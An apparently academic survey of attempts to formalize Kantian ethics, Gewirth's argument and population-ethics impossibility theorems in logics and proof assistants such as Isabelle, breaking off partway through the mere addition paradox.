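One of Kant's examples is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing he won't. If everyone short of money did this, nobody would believe such promises, and his own would get him nothing.

Philosophers disagree about where the contradiction lies. On the logical reading, promising would no longer exist in that world, so he couldn't make a false promise. This reading has trouble explaining why murder is wrong, because murder remains possible however many people commit it. On the practical reading, which Christine Korsgaard defends, the maxim fails because the act would no longer achieve its purpose. This rules out murdering a rival to get a job, because if everyone did this, you couldn't count on surviving to keep the job. But it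 also seems to forbid going to the beach at dawn to have it to yourself, because the beach would be crowded if everyone did that.

### How many false promises does it take?

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, builds a logic for the practical reading and tests it on Karli, who wants money to travel and considers making a false promise to her friend Jan. The logic turns her maxim into a universal law by replacing names with variables: everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to someone. The proof also needs three facts about the world:

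- Someone else wants travel money.
- A promise to repay gets you the money only if the lender believes it.
- Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The universal law and the first fact imply that someone makes a false promise. The third fact then implies that nobody believes promises, and the second implies that Karli's promise won't get her the money. But in this logic, acting on a maxim includes willing that the act brings about its purpose, so Karli wills both that her promise gets her the money and that it doesn't.

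Kant says that people would stop believing promises, but he doesn't say how many false promises that would take. Under Olson's third fact, one is enough. Karli's own false promise therefore destroys all trust, and her maxim contradicts itself before anyone universalizes it. If anyone has made a false promise, nobody believes Karli even when she promises sincerely, and the test forbids her sincere promise too. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add words like "few" and "most" to the logic. The verdict will then depend on how much deceit lenders tolerate.

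Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, build their method around this dependence. They extend a modal logic that Hooker and Kim developed in 2018. Applied to a plan of action, their principles produce a "test proposition", and the plan is ethical only if observation shows that the proposition is true. For the false promise, the proposition would be something like "a false promise could still get me a loan if everyone in my position made one". Leaving this factual question to observation is sensible, but it means that two people who accept Kant's principle can reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about how lenders would respond.

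### Describing the maxim

The verdict also depends on how narrowly someone describes the maxim. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) gives the example of a man whose maxim is to lie for easy money whenever he is called John Doe. The maxim passes because there are too few John Does to damage anyone's trust. Singh calls this the tailoring objection. Excluding the name as morally irrelevant would require a definition of relevance, which the test doesn't provide. Singh also considers a man whose maxim is that, being a man, he will marry a man. This seems to fail, since reproduction would stop if all men did so. If his maxim is instead to marry the man he loves, it passes, even though both maxims could describe the same wedding.

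Korsgaard defends Kant by redescribing the maxim. A murderer comes to your door looking for his victim, and Kant's critics say the test forbids you to lie to him. Korsgaard replies that the murderer is hiding his intentions, so your maxim is really to lie to a liar, which passes the test. She accepts that this doesn't cover a murderer who announces his plans, and thinks you should refuse to answer him.

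Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims to prevent people from tailoring a maxim to pass the test, but they can tailor the description of the act instead. As he points out, a murder described as "destroying a collection of cells" may pass.

### Powers's objections

In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Thomas Powers (2005) warned that a simple consistency test might be vacuous, forbidding only maxims that are obviously contradictory. Karli's case supports him, since no contradiction follows without the facts about lenders. He suggested adding subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules, but those additions may then supply much of the moral content.

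His other worry was that moral reasoning may be non-monotonic, meaning that new information can cancel a conclusion. For example, we withdraw a charge of false promising when we learn that the speaker was acting on stage. In ordinary logic a new premise never cancels a conclusion, so in Olson's logic new facts can turn a permission into a prohibition but never the reverse, unless someone restates the maxim. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered two alternatives to plain deduction, one based on non-monotonic logic and one resembling the way people revise their beliefs.

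Consistency tests also pose a computational problem. A maxim passes if no contradiction follows, so a program must show that none can be derived before it permits an act. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every set of statements in first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". A systematic search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but it may never end if there is none. A program can therefore confirm any prohibition, given enough time, but not every permission. Finding a model settles many cases, though some consistent sets of statements have only infinite models. Benzmüller and colleagues note that many deontic logics without "all" and "some" are decidable, but stating that everyone acts on a maxim requires "all", unless the program works from a fixed list of people.

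### Persons as ends

Powers didn't give a detailed formalization, and in 2018 the universal-law test was still, in effect, an open problem. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) therefore took up a different principle of Kant's, that we must never treat people merely as means. In its version, an action that treats someone as a means must also treat them as an end, which requires that at least one of the agent's goals benefits that person and none harms them.

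This requirement is surprisingly strict. For example, if Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice pleased, everyone gains, but the action is forbidden because Alice's happiness isn't one of Bob's goals. The same action becomes permissible if he adds her happiness to his goals. By the same reasoning, a taxi passenger must have the driver's earnings among her goals.

Lindner and Bentzen's formalization of Kant exposed two readings of treating people as "means". On the first, you treat people as means if something that brings about your goal affects them. On the second, you do so if any direct consequence of your action affects them. If you divert a tram from five people towards one, the first reading permits it, because the one person's death doesn't help to save the five, while the second forbids it. Lindner and Bentzen let the user choose between the readings. Neither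 reading forbids leaving someone to drown, so they added a principle that requires agents to choose, among permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. They found no satisfactory way to represent Kant's duty to develop one's talents.

### Singh's test in Isabelle

Singh used Isabelle to add the universal-law test to Carmo and Jones's logic as an axiom. In her version, a maxim is effective when its goal comes about if and only if the agent wills the maxim. A maxim that stops being effective when everyone wills it is prohibited.

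Singh compared her axiom with two rivals on eight tests drawn from the literature on Kant. Her version passed all eight, and Carmo and Jones's logic on its own failed all eight. A formalization that Moshe Kroy published in 1976, which holds that whatever is permissible for one person is permissible for everyone, passed two, because it adds something to the underlying logic and makes duties the same for everybody. But it allowed contradictory duties, didn't treat a duty to do two things as equivalent to a duty to do each, and had no way to represent maxims. It also couldn't prohibit acts that not everyone can do at once, acts that exploit a convention, as false promises do, or natural acts such as murder. These results count heavily against Kroy's version, since a world in which everyone may lie satisfies his principle.

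Her version seems to prohibit far too much. The axiom applies only to "well-formed" maxims, because Singh found that it becomes inconsistent if it also covers maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". She meant to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, but her formula requires "if the circumstances hold, the agent does the act" to be false at every possible world. A material conditional with a true then-part is never false, so the agent does not do the act at any world. This means that everyone wills the maxim at no world, so "if everyone wills it, it isn't effective" is true because it has no counterexample, and every well-formed maxim is prohibited.

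Singh's proof that lying is wrong fits this diagnosis. It assumes that the act is a lie and that universal lying would destroy trust, but none of its steps cites either assumption. She also proves that joking is permissible. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", that proof can succeed only if its assumptions are inconsistent, because the definitions prohibit jokes too. Nitpick did find a model of the axiom, but a consistent rule can still forbid far too much. The likely repair is small. The conditional should be false at *some* world, which is all her prose description requires.

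### Gewirth's argument

Gewirth tried to derive morality from the bare fact that people act for purposes. His conclusion, the Principle of Generic Consistency, is that every agent must accept that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. In outline:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
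5. I therefore have a claim right to them, so others ought not to interfere.
6. Every other agent has the same right.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, rebuilt this in Isabelle, again using Carmo and Jones's logic. Gewirth's stated premises were that agents value their purposes, that they value whatever they need for those purposes, and that they need freedom and well-being for all of them. These were not enough. The Isabelle file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, also contains these assumptions:

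- Being an agent is an essential property of whoever has it.
- If something is good for an agent by definition, it ought to happen, provided it is possible.
- Freedom and well-being are possible for everyone and guaranteed to no one.
- If something ought to happen, it ought to be possible.
- Someone is interfering with a state of affairs exactly when it isn't actually possible.

Most of these assumptions support the move from step 4 to step 5, where a sceptic would object anyway, because needing something doesn't obviously give you a right to it. In the second assumption, "good" is relative to an agent but "ought" isn't, so an egoist can agree that his freedom is good for him and still deny that it ought to exist from anyone else's point of view. The last assumption is also odd, since it implies that somebody has interfered when an earthquake makes someone's well-being impossible.

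Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, report that Nitpick found a model of the premises with one individual and two worlds, and that Isabelle checks the whole proof in under a second. They first proved that each agent has the right from its own point of view. In April 2019 they added a stronger theorem, which states that all agents have the right from every agent's point of view.

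But after step 2, the checked proof never uses the premise that I act for a purpose. The formal premises therefore imply that every individual has the right, whether or not it is an agent, even though the right was supposed to come from agency.

The cause is the assumption that what is good by definition ought to happen. Formally, the assumption is that a conditional duty, O(q | p), holds for every possible state of affairs q, where p is "q is good for this agent by definition". In Carmo and Jones's logic, O(q | p) can hold only if p and q are true together at some world. It follows that every possible state of affairs is good by definition for everyone. Lacking freedom and well-being is one of those states, so the same steps give everyone a claim right to lack them. The premises remain consistent because the Isabelle version of the logic allows duties to conflict, as Singh's tests showed.

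Replacing the conditional duty with an ordinary "if" fixes this. The proof must then start from the agent's purposes, as Gewirth's does, and it still reaches his conclusion. The assumption that agency is essential, which the proof did not need before, now makes freedom and well-being good by definition for every agent.

### Faults in the encoding and gaps in the argument

Defenders of Kant and Gewirth can rightly attribute some of these failures to the encoding. Neither philosopher is responsible for Singh's definition of a well-formed maxim or for the conditional duty in the Gewirth proof, and correcting such mistakes leaves their arguments as strong as they were.

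Other problems remain after the corrections. Kant doesn't say which circumstances belong in a maxim or how much deceit would destroy the practice of promising, and whether the false promise passes his test depends on the answers. Gewirth's stated premises don't imply his conclusion without an added principle for inferring "ought" from "good for me". Because they depend on these unstated choices, both arguments are incomplete, even if they can be completed consistently.

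Kantians can reply that describing a maxim properly probably takes moral judgment, as Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill, both cited by Olson, have argued, and that no sensible person would describe a murder as destroying cells. This reply rules out absurd descriptions, but if people need moral judgment to state the maxim, they already have some of the moral knowledge the test was supposed to give them, and a machine without that judgment can't run the test alone.

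This reply is harder for Gewirth to use. His defender Deryck Beyleveld writes that the argument is meant to give its conclusion the same status, for any agent, as the principle of noncontradiction. The added premises would need that status too, but an egoist can reject the step from "good for me" to "ought" without contradicting himself.

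## Comparing populations of different size: the impossibility theorems

Kant's and Gewirth's arguments are about how people may treat one another. Moral theories also need an axiology, which ranks outcomes as better or worse. Ranking is hardest when the outcomes contain different numbers of people, as they usually do when a government decides about climate change, childcare or war. A population axiology compares possible populations of any size. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) how hard it is to find an acceptable one, and others have since turned his puzzles into impossibility theorems.

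### Total, average and critical-level views

Suppose a number measures how good each person's life is for them. Zero is neutral, a positive number means that the life is worth living, and a negative number means that it is bad for the person living it. For n people with welfare levels w₁ to wₙ, three simple axiologies give the value V of the population:

- Total: V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ
- Average: V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n
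- Critical-level: V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c), where c is a fixed positive level that a new life has to exceed before it makes the world better.

These formulas always agree about populations of the same size. They disagree only when the number of people varies.

On the total view, ten billion people at welfare 100 have a value of one trillion. Any population of more than a trillion people at welfare 1 is therefore better, although their lives are barely worth living. The total view thus implies that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The same problem arises with small populations. In *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, Sakamoto (2022) compares ten people at 10, a decent quality of life, with 101 people at 1, who barely survive in poverty,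 and the total view favours the 101.

The average view avoids this, since an average of 10 is better than an average of 1. But suppose the ten people at 10 already exist, and we can add either a hundred people at 1 or one person at −1. Adding the hundred lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding the one lowers it only to 9. On the average view, it is therefore better to add one person whose life is bad for them than a hundred people whose lives are worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the Sadistic Conclusion.

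Critical-level views also imply that adding miserable lives can be better than adding lives worth living. With a critical level of 5, a life at 1 counts as −4, so adding even a trillion such lives lowers the total. Adding a thousand people at 1 changes the total by 1,000 × (1 − 5) = −4,000, which is worse than the change of 10 × (−5 − 5) = −100 from adding ten people at −5.

A critical level also leaves a version of the Repugnant Conclusion in place for lives just above that level. With the level at 5, ten billion people at 100 have a value of 950 billion, so more than 950 billion people at 6 would be better. Whether that is repugnant depends on how good a life at 6 is. A defender could raise the critical level to 50, so that only good lives add value, but then a billion people at 49 have a value of minus one billion, which is worse than a single person at 50, whose value is zero.

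### From small steps to the Repugnant Conclusion

A cleverer formula might seem to be the answer. Arrhenius proved six theorems that rule out whole classes of formulas at once, without examining any of them individually. His proofs are long, and in 2016 the philosopher Teruji Thomas rewrote them in a much shorter form. The simplest theorem in Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius’s Impossibility Theorems*, uses two conditions:

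- Egalitarian Dominance: if everyone in one population has the same welfare, and everyone in another population of the same size has less, the equal population is better.
- Quantity: if everyone in a population has the same positive welfare, then some larger population at the next level down is at least as good.

Thomas represents welfare levels by whole numbers and assumes that the gap between neighbouring levels is tiny, like the benefit of eating one gram of chocolate. Levels 1 to 3 are lives barely worth living, and we can let 100 be an excellent life. Write m[100] for m people at level 100, X ≼ Y for "Y is at least as good as X", and X ≺ Y for "Y is better than X". The full proof is:

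1. Start with any number m of people at level 100. By Quantity, there is a number Q₁ such that m[100] ≼ Q₁[99].
2. Apply Quantity again to these Q₁ people. There is a number Q₂ such that Q₁[99] ≼ Q₂[98].
3. Continue down to level 2, which takes 98 applications in all: m[100] ≼ Q₁[99] ≼ Q₂[98] ≼ … ≼ Q₉₈[2].
4. By Egalitarian Dominance, Q₉₈[2] ≺ Q₉₈[3].
5. By transitivity, m[100] ≺ Q₉₈[3].

Since m could be any number, this is the Repugnant Conclusion. Nearly every step of the proof uses Quantity, which shows only that the huge population is at least as good, so Egalitarian Dominance is needed to show that it is better. If every step down requires twice as many people, these conditions imply that a population of about 3 × 10³⁹ people at level 3 is better than one of ten billion people at level 100. The proof would also work with a far larger number, as long as it is finite.

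Someone who rejects the conclusion but accepts the other assumptions has to reject Quantity at some level. At that level, no number of extra people could make up for the loss of a gram's worth of chocolate each. That is awkward, but many people would still reject Quantity because it assumes from the start that more lives can make up for worse ones. Arrhenius therefore looked for conditions that are harder to deny.

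### The sixth theorem

His strongest result appears in Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*. It concerns Egalitarian Dominance and four other conditions, all of which apply when other things are equal:

- General Non-Extreme Priority: a slight loss for one person, however badly off, is acceptable if enough other people rise from lives barely worth living to excellent ones.
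- Non-Elitism: a slight loss for one person is acceptable if enough worse-off people rise to the level that person falls to.
- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those bad lives.
- Weak Quality Addition: there is some number of horrible lives such that, whoever else exists, adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding the horrible lives along with any number of lives barely worth living.

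Weak Quality Addition replaces a ban on the Repugnant Conclusion, a conclusion some philosophers are willing to accept. It rules out the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which is worse because the larger population also contains people in torment. The total view implies this conclusion too. It ranks ten billion people at welfare 100 below a population with ten billion at −100 and more than two trillion at 1.

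The proof begins by combining slight losses into large ones. Non-Elitism lets one person fall from 100 to 99 if enough people rise from 1 to 99. Everyone now at 99 can then fall to 98 if enough other people rise from 1 to 98, and so on down to 2. So any number of people may fall from 100 to 2 if enough others rise from 1 to 2. Applying General Non-Extreme Priority repeatedly in a similar way shows that any number of people may fall from 3 to −100 if enough others rise from 3 to 100.

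The main argument, slightly simplified from Thomas's version, goes through five populations:

1. Some people are at 100, and many more are at 3.
2. Some of the people at 3 fall to −100, and enough others rise from 3 to 100. This is at least as good as population 1, by repeated General Non-Extreme Priority.
3. People at level 1, as many as we like, replace the people at −100. This is at least as good as population 2, by Weak Non-Sadism.
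4. Everyone at 100 falls to 2, and enough people rise from 1 to 2. This is at least as good as population 3, by repeated Non-Elitism.
5. The same number of people exist as in population 4, but all of them are at 3. This is better, by Egalitarian Dominance.

Population 5 is therefore better than population 1. Both contain the people who began at 3, so we can treat those people as a fixed background. Adding the excellent lives to this background is worse than adding enough lives at 3.

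Applying General Non-Extreme Priority once more introduces the horrible lives. Some of the people at 3 fall to −100 while others rise to 100, and those who rise become part of the background. Adding horrible lives and enough barely good ones to this larger background is then better than adding any given number of excellent lives. Weak Quality Addition forbids this, so no axiology meets all five conditions.

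Thomas found a mistake in this last stage of Arrhenius's own proof. In the 2011 version of Weak Quality Addition, the number of horrible lives could depend on the background population. But the proof adds to the background everyone who rises to 100, and the number who must rise depends on the number of horrible lives. So Arrhenius chose the number of horrible lives to suit one background and then used it with another.

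Thomas showed that the argument works if the same number of horrible lives must work for every background. Weak Quality Addition is stated this way in the list above, which makes the condition slightly stronger than the original and the theorem slightly weaker. He thinks the resulting conclusion is "not much less" repugnant than the one Arrhenius wanted, though he admits that the difference between them is hard to understand. Thomas noticed Arrhenius's faulty step by using a better notation, but a proof assistant would also have rejected it.

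### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and others published a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh, Spears et al.). They agreed that an axiology can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They didn't endorse the conclusion itself, and they disagreed about why implying it shouldn't rule out an axiology.

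Some philosophers distrust the intuition that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant. People can't picture huge numbers and are bad at adding up many small amounts. They may imagine themselves as members of the better-off population. They may also confuse a life barely worth living with a bad one. Sakamoto's example of 10 people and 101 people partly answers the point about huge numbers, because the totals are small and many readers will still dislike the result. But he describes the 101 as barely surviving in poverty, which sounds like a bad life, so his example may also show how easily readers confuse the two.

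Others read the impossibility theorems as arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion. They reason that if every premise is more plausible than the denial of the conclusion, we should accept the conclusion. Late in life, Parfit came to think he had been wrong to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seemed implausible.

The signatories also note that rival views have repugnant implications when some people exist regardless of what we do. Suppose a thousand people have lived at welfare level −10. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average to about −8.9, but adding ten thousand people at 1 raises it to 0, so the average view favours adding the ten thousand. This weakens the case for the average view, though it doesn't make the total view more attractive.

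Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion avoids the proof from Quantity but not the sixth theorem. Avoiding that theorem in the same way requires accepting that adding horrible lives plus enough barely good ones can be better than adding excellent lives. Arrhenius points out that someone might accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject the Very Repugnant one by giving more weight to suffering than to happiness, but that weight would have to be unlimited, or the value of additional happy lives would need a ceiling. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, then on the total view enough barely good lives still outweigh the suffering.

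### Can small steps connect an excellent life to a terrible one?

Arrhenius's proofs assume that a finite number of slight losses leads from an excellent life to a terrible one. He argued that this assumption is harmless because, if there are infinitely many levels of welfare, we can pick out a finite series of them with gaps as small as we like. Carlson's *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics* (2015) shows that having infinitely many levels doesn't guarantee such a series.

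A story by the philosopher Roger Crisp, which Elliott Thornley retells in his work on the theorems, illustrates the idea. A soul waiting to be born can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster that feels mild pleasure. Haydn will die at 77, but the oyster can live as long as the soul likes. Many people think that each extra day makes the oyster's life better by the same small amount, but that no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

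Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* describes an axiology of this kind, called Lexical Totalism. It gives each life a pair of numbers (h, l), where h measures higher goods such as love, autonomy and meaning, and l measures lower goods such as simple pleasure. The life with the larger h is better, and l matters only when the h's are equal, just as the second letters of two words affect their order in a dictionary only when the first letters match. Similarly, one population is better than another if its total h is larger, or if the total h's are equal and its total l is larger.

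Suppose Haydn's life is (10, 0) and an oyster's is (0, 500). A slight loss of welfare changes only the second number, so repeated losses take Haydn's life to (10, −1), (10, −2), and so on, but never lower the 10. No finite series of slight losses connects an excellent life to a barely good one, so the proof from Quantity can't get from one to the other.

Lexical Totalism satisfies all five conditions of the sixth theorem. Weak Quality Addition holds because excellent lives raise the population's h, horrible lives lower it, and barely good lives don't affect it. General Non-Extreme Priority holds because someone's slight loss reduces only l, so raising even one other person to an excellent life makes up for it. Lexical Totalism also satisfies Non-Elitism, because a slight loss of lower goods never outweighs larger gains for enough other people. Carlson concludes that Arrhenius hasn't shown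 that a satisfactory axiology is impossible.

One objection is that love, autonomy and meaning also come in degrees. If a slightly less meaningful life is only slightly worse, small steps could still lead from Haydn's life to the oyster's. One reply, which Carlson develops from an idea of James Griffin's, is that an excellent life needs a combination of goods such as friendship, knowledge and freedom. If a life lacks one of these goods, improving the others never makes it excellent, and adding the missing one is more than a slight improvement. This reply is plausible, but it means that whether a satisfactory axiology exists depends on an unsettled question about what makes a life good.

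Lexical Totalism also conflicts with Inequality Aversion, a condition in two of Arrhenius's other theorems. Imagine a population made up of some people with lives like Haydn's and a vast number of oysters that live 99 years. The condition requires that, if there are enough oysters, it would be at least as good if everyone, including the people like Haydn, instead had the life of an oyster that lives 100 years. This is false under Lexical Totalism, and many people would reject it too. Arrhenius supports the condition by deriving it from Non-Elitism, but the derivation also relies on small steps. Carlson adds that the condition has little to do with inequality, since the ordinary total view satisfies it but gives no weight to how evenly welfare is distributed.

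### Thornley's theorem about risk

Thornley grants that Lexical Totalism escapes the original theorems, but he argues that it doesn't in practice. Nobody ever knows for certain which population a choice will produce. A minister who makes childcare cheaper can't know how many children will be born as a result. So we need a ranking of prospects, meaning options that may lead to various populations with various probabilities.

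He therefore replaces slight losses with slight risks. His version of Non-Elitism requires only that a tiny added risk of a loss for one person is acceptable if enough worse-off people gain. The risk could be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If a coin with that chance of landing heads had been tossed a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of even one head would be less than 10⁻⁷³.

The rest of the proof repeats this step. Suppose one person has a life with autonomy, and many others have only simple pleasures:

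1. Add a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ risk that this person loses autonomy and is left with simple pleasures, and give g other people slightly more pleasure, where g is large enough to make up for the risk. The result is at least as good.
2. Add the same risk again, and give another g people slightly more pleasure. The result is still at least as good.
3. After 10¹⁰⁰ steps, the person is certain to lose autonomy, and g × 10¹⁰⁰ others have gained a little pleasure.

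By transitivity, the last outcome is at least as good as the first, so a series of small risks links outcomes that a series of small welfare losses could not. Thornley treats General Non-Extreme Priority in the same way, and Arrhenius's proof then works without the assumption about small steps.

Lexical Totalism rejects the first of these steps, because the risk slightly lowers the expected amount of higher goods and no amount of extra pleasure can compensate for that. Its defenders must hold that it is wrong to expose one person to an almost nonexistent risk for the sake of any number of small benefits to others. Treating higher goods as infinitely valuable to avoid this would make things worse, because a 1% chance of Haydn's life would then have the same infinite expected value as a certainty of it. Thornley's theorem makes the idea that some goods outrank others very demanding in real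 choices, since they all involve risk, but it doesn't refute the idea.

### Incomparable populations and circular rankings

Some philosophers think that populations of very different sizes can't always be compared. This doesn't by itself avoid the impossibility theorems, since Arrhenius never assumes that every two populations can be compared. His conditions do require certain populations to be at least as good as others. Someone who calls those populations incomparable is rejecting one of his conditions, and needs to explain which one and why. For example, a critic of Quantity might argue that a population at welfare level 57 is incomparable with any larger population at level 56. That is more modest than claiming that the population at 57 is better, but it still means that no increase in numbers can make up for a tiny loss in welfare.

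Giving up transitivity would block every proof discussed so far, because each depends on a chain of comparisons. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested that the puzzles about populations give us reason to abandon it. Others, including John Broome, think transitivity is part of the meaning of "better". Parent and Benzmüller look for a position between these two views by studying weaker forms of transitivity.

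Arrhenius also replies that someone who gives up transitivity to avoid a contradiction would face a moral dilemma instead. He has proved versions of his theorems that don't use transitivity and are about which choices are wrong rather than which populations are better. They describe situations in which every available option is forbidden. Carlson doubts that these versions succeed, because they rely on a counterpart of Inequality Aversion. If it is better to give many people lives like Haydn's than to give a larger number of oysters an extra year, choosing the oysters can be wrong even if the other choice isn't.

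### Avoiding both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion

Sakamoto asks what a theory must give up to avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion. He begins with conditions that economists often use. One is continuity, which rules out sudden jumps in a ranking when someone's welfare changes by a tiny amount. Another is that sharing the same total welfare equally never makes a population worse. He also considers the less familiar condition that adding one person at zero welfare doesn't make things worse overall if everyone else gains enough.

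These conditions can't all hold if we also avoid both conclusions and accept that raising everyone in an equal population to the same higher level is an improvement. The proof is short. Take ten people at 100:

1. Raising them all enough, say to 200, makes up for adding one person at zero.
2. Adding further people at zero then makes no difference. If the Sadistic Conclusion is false, adding one life just above zero is at least as good as adding any number just below it, and adding any number just above zero is at least as good as adding one just below. As these lives get closer to zero, continuity forces adding one and adding many to be equally good.
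3. So let a million people be at zero. Sharing the total of 2,000 equally among everyone gives each person just under 0.002, and this is at least as good.
4. Giving each of them exactly 0.002 is better still.

A population of about a million people with lives barely worth living is therefore better than a population of ten people at welfare level 100. The same reasoning works for any starting population and any positive welfare level, however low, so the Repugnant Conclusion follows.

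Sakamoto then constructs a rule that drops the condition about adding a person at zero. The rule values a population by adding two parts. The first rises with total welfare but can never exceed a fixed limit. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare (the nth root of the product of the n welfare levels), or zero if anyone is at or below zero. If the limit on the first part is 1, ten billion people at welfare 100 have a value of about 101, and adding one person at zero cuts this to about 1. A single person at welfare 2 has a value of more than 2, so the rule ranks that one life above the ten billion lives at 100 plus the one at zero.

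Another of his rules keeps that condition but gives up continuity. It compares the suffering in two populations first and considers happiness only if the suffering is equal. It therefore ranks a population of ten billion people, with one at a welfare of −0.001 and the rest at 100, below a single person at 1. Sakamoto calls both rules unacceptable and presents them as evidence that avoiding the two conclusions is not enough.

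He also tries a stricter ban on sadism, under which adding a better group of people is always better than adding a worse group, whoever else exists. If adding a person at some welfare level makes no difference to the value of at least one population, this principle implies that the same is true of every population. Together with the conditions about equality and raising everyone's welfare, it implies, as a critical-level view does, that a large enough population just above that level is better than any population with excellent lives.

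Dropping the case in which adding a person makes no difference allows a rule that always ranks a smaller population as better. This rule ranks one person in agony above two people in bliss, so by its own standards it never breaks the ban. Sakamoto finds the rule absurd, but it shows that reasonable-looking axioms can fail to exclude even a dreadful theory.

He thinks two kinds of theory remain worth considering. Critical-level views satisfy the stricter principle and imply a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. The other kind lets the value of new people depend on who else exists, so whether we should have more children could depend on how well people lived ten thousand years ago.

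### Rejecting the conditions

The philosopher Simon Knutsson thinks much of this effort is unnecessary. He holds that happiness can never make up for someone else's suffering, and that adding people never makes an outcome better in itself (Knutsson 2024). He also denies that positive welfare exists. He favours theories such as Clark Wolf's, which ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain. Such theories are close in structure to the rule that Sakamoto dismissed as unacceptable, which compares suffering before happiness.

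Knutsson mainly objects to General Non-Extreme Priority. Applying it once makes one person slightly worse off, but applying it repeatedly allows any number of people to live in torment if enough others gain. Arrhenius acknowledged this implication in his doctoral dissertation and expected some theorists to dislike it. Knutsson thinks the implication is a good reason to reject the condition. Four of the six theorems depend on happiness making up for other people's suffering, and the other two compare different levels of positive welfare, so none of the six is a problem for his view.

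Knutsson is right that a theorem can't refute someone who denies one of its premises. His alternative, however, implies that the best possible population is an empty one, so billions of people with wonderful lives and one headache between them would be worse than nobody at all. Knutsson accepts this, but most people wouldn't, and they would have to find a different premise to reject.

He also questions whether the conditions are much better supported because population ethicists find them obvious. People who think the subject is largely settled have little reason to write a dissertation on it, so those who publish may be unusually inclined to see a paradox. He may well be right, but this doesn't show which condition is false.

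Arrhenius draws the more drastic lesson that if our most carefully considered moral beliefs are inconsistent, it seems that no moral theory can be justified. In *Impossible Ethics*, Moberger (2024) replies with the example of a lottery that has a trillion tickets and one winner. It is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose. These beliefs can't all be true, since one ticket has to win, but people who hold them are still extremely reliable about which tickets will lose. An inconsistency therefore doesn't show that the beliefs involved are unreliable in general.

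Moberger argues that an inconsistency is less threatening when one belief is weaker than the others or rests on different considerations, because we can then reject it and keep the rest. If someone proved that 1 + 1 = 2 contradicts 2 + 2 = 4, we would have no idea which to give up, because both are equally compelling. The conditions in Arrhenius's theorems look more like the first case. Quantity is easier to doubt than Egalitarian Dominance, and people who give priority to suffering have a clear reason to reject General Non-Extreme Priority without doubting that it is better for everyone to be better off.

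## The mere addition paradox in a proof assistant

Giving up transitivity altogether is a drastic way to avoid the impossibility theorems if a weaker condition would be enough. Parent and Benzmüller used Isabelle to test several weaker conditions on the mere addition paradox, a small puzzle of Parfit's. The paradox takes one step towards the Repugnant Conclusion, and repeating that step reaches it.

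### Three premises about three populations

Suppose that population A consists of ten people with excellent lives, at welfare 100. A+ contains the same ten lives and ten more at 40, which are worth living but less good. B contains 20 people, all at 75. The paradox has three premises:

1. A is better than B.
2. A+ is at least as good as A, because adding lives worth living can't make a population worse.
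3. B is better than A+, because it has the same number of people, a higher average and total, and no inequality.

If "better" is transitive, premises 1 and 3 imply that A is better than A+, which contradicts premise 2.

Each of the simple axiologies contradicts a premise. The total view contradicts premise 1, since B's total is 1,500 and A's is 1,000. The average view contradicts premise 2, since the extra people lower the average from 100 to 70. A critical-level view with its level at 60 also contradicts premise 2, because each life at 40 then counts as −20.

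The support for premise 1 is indirect. If B were better than A, similar reasoning would make some larger and poorer population C better than B, and so on down to Z, where lives are barely worth living. Parent and Benzmüller conclude that anyone who ranks A above Z has to rank A above B. This doesn't follow, because the reasoning might fail at a later step instead. But the paradox would then arise at that step, so the objection makes little difference.

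### Turning the premises into permissions

The premises compare populations, but system E, the logic of conditional duties that Parent and Benzmüller use, ranks possible worlds. They therefore treat A, A+ and B as statements that are true at some worlds and false at others, and translate the comparisons into permissions and obligations:

- "A+ is at least as good as A" becomes "if A or A+ is true, A+ is permitted", or P(A+ / A ∨ A+).
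- "A is better than B" becomes "if A or B is true, A is permitted and B is forbidden", or P(A / A ∨ B) ∧ O(¬B / A ∨ B).
- "B is better than A+" becomes "if A+ or B is true, B is permitted and A+ is forbidden", or P(B / A+ ∨ B) ∧ O(¬A+ / A+ ∨ B).

Roughly, a statement is permitted under a condition if it is true in at least one of the best worlds where the condition holds, and forbidden if it is true in none of them. "Best" can mean optimal (at least as good as every alternative) or maximal (no alternative is better), and Parent and Benzmüller tried both.

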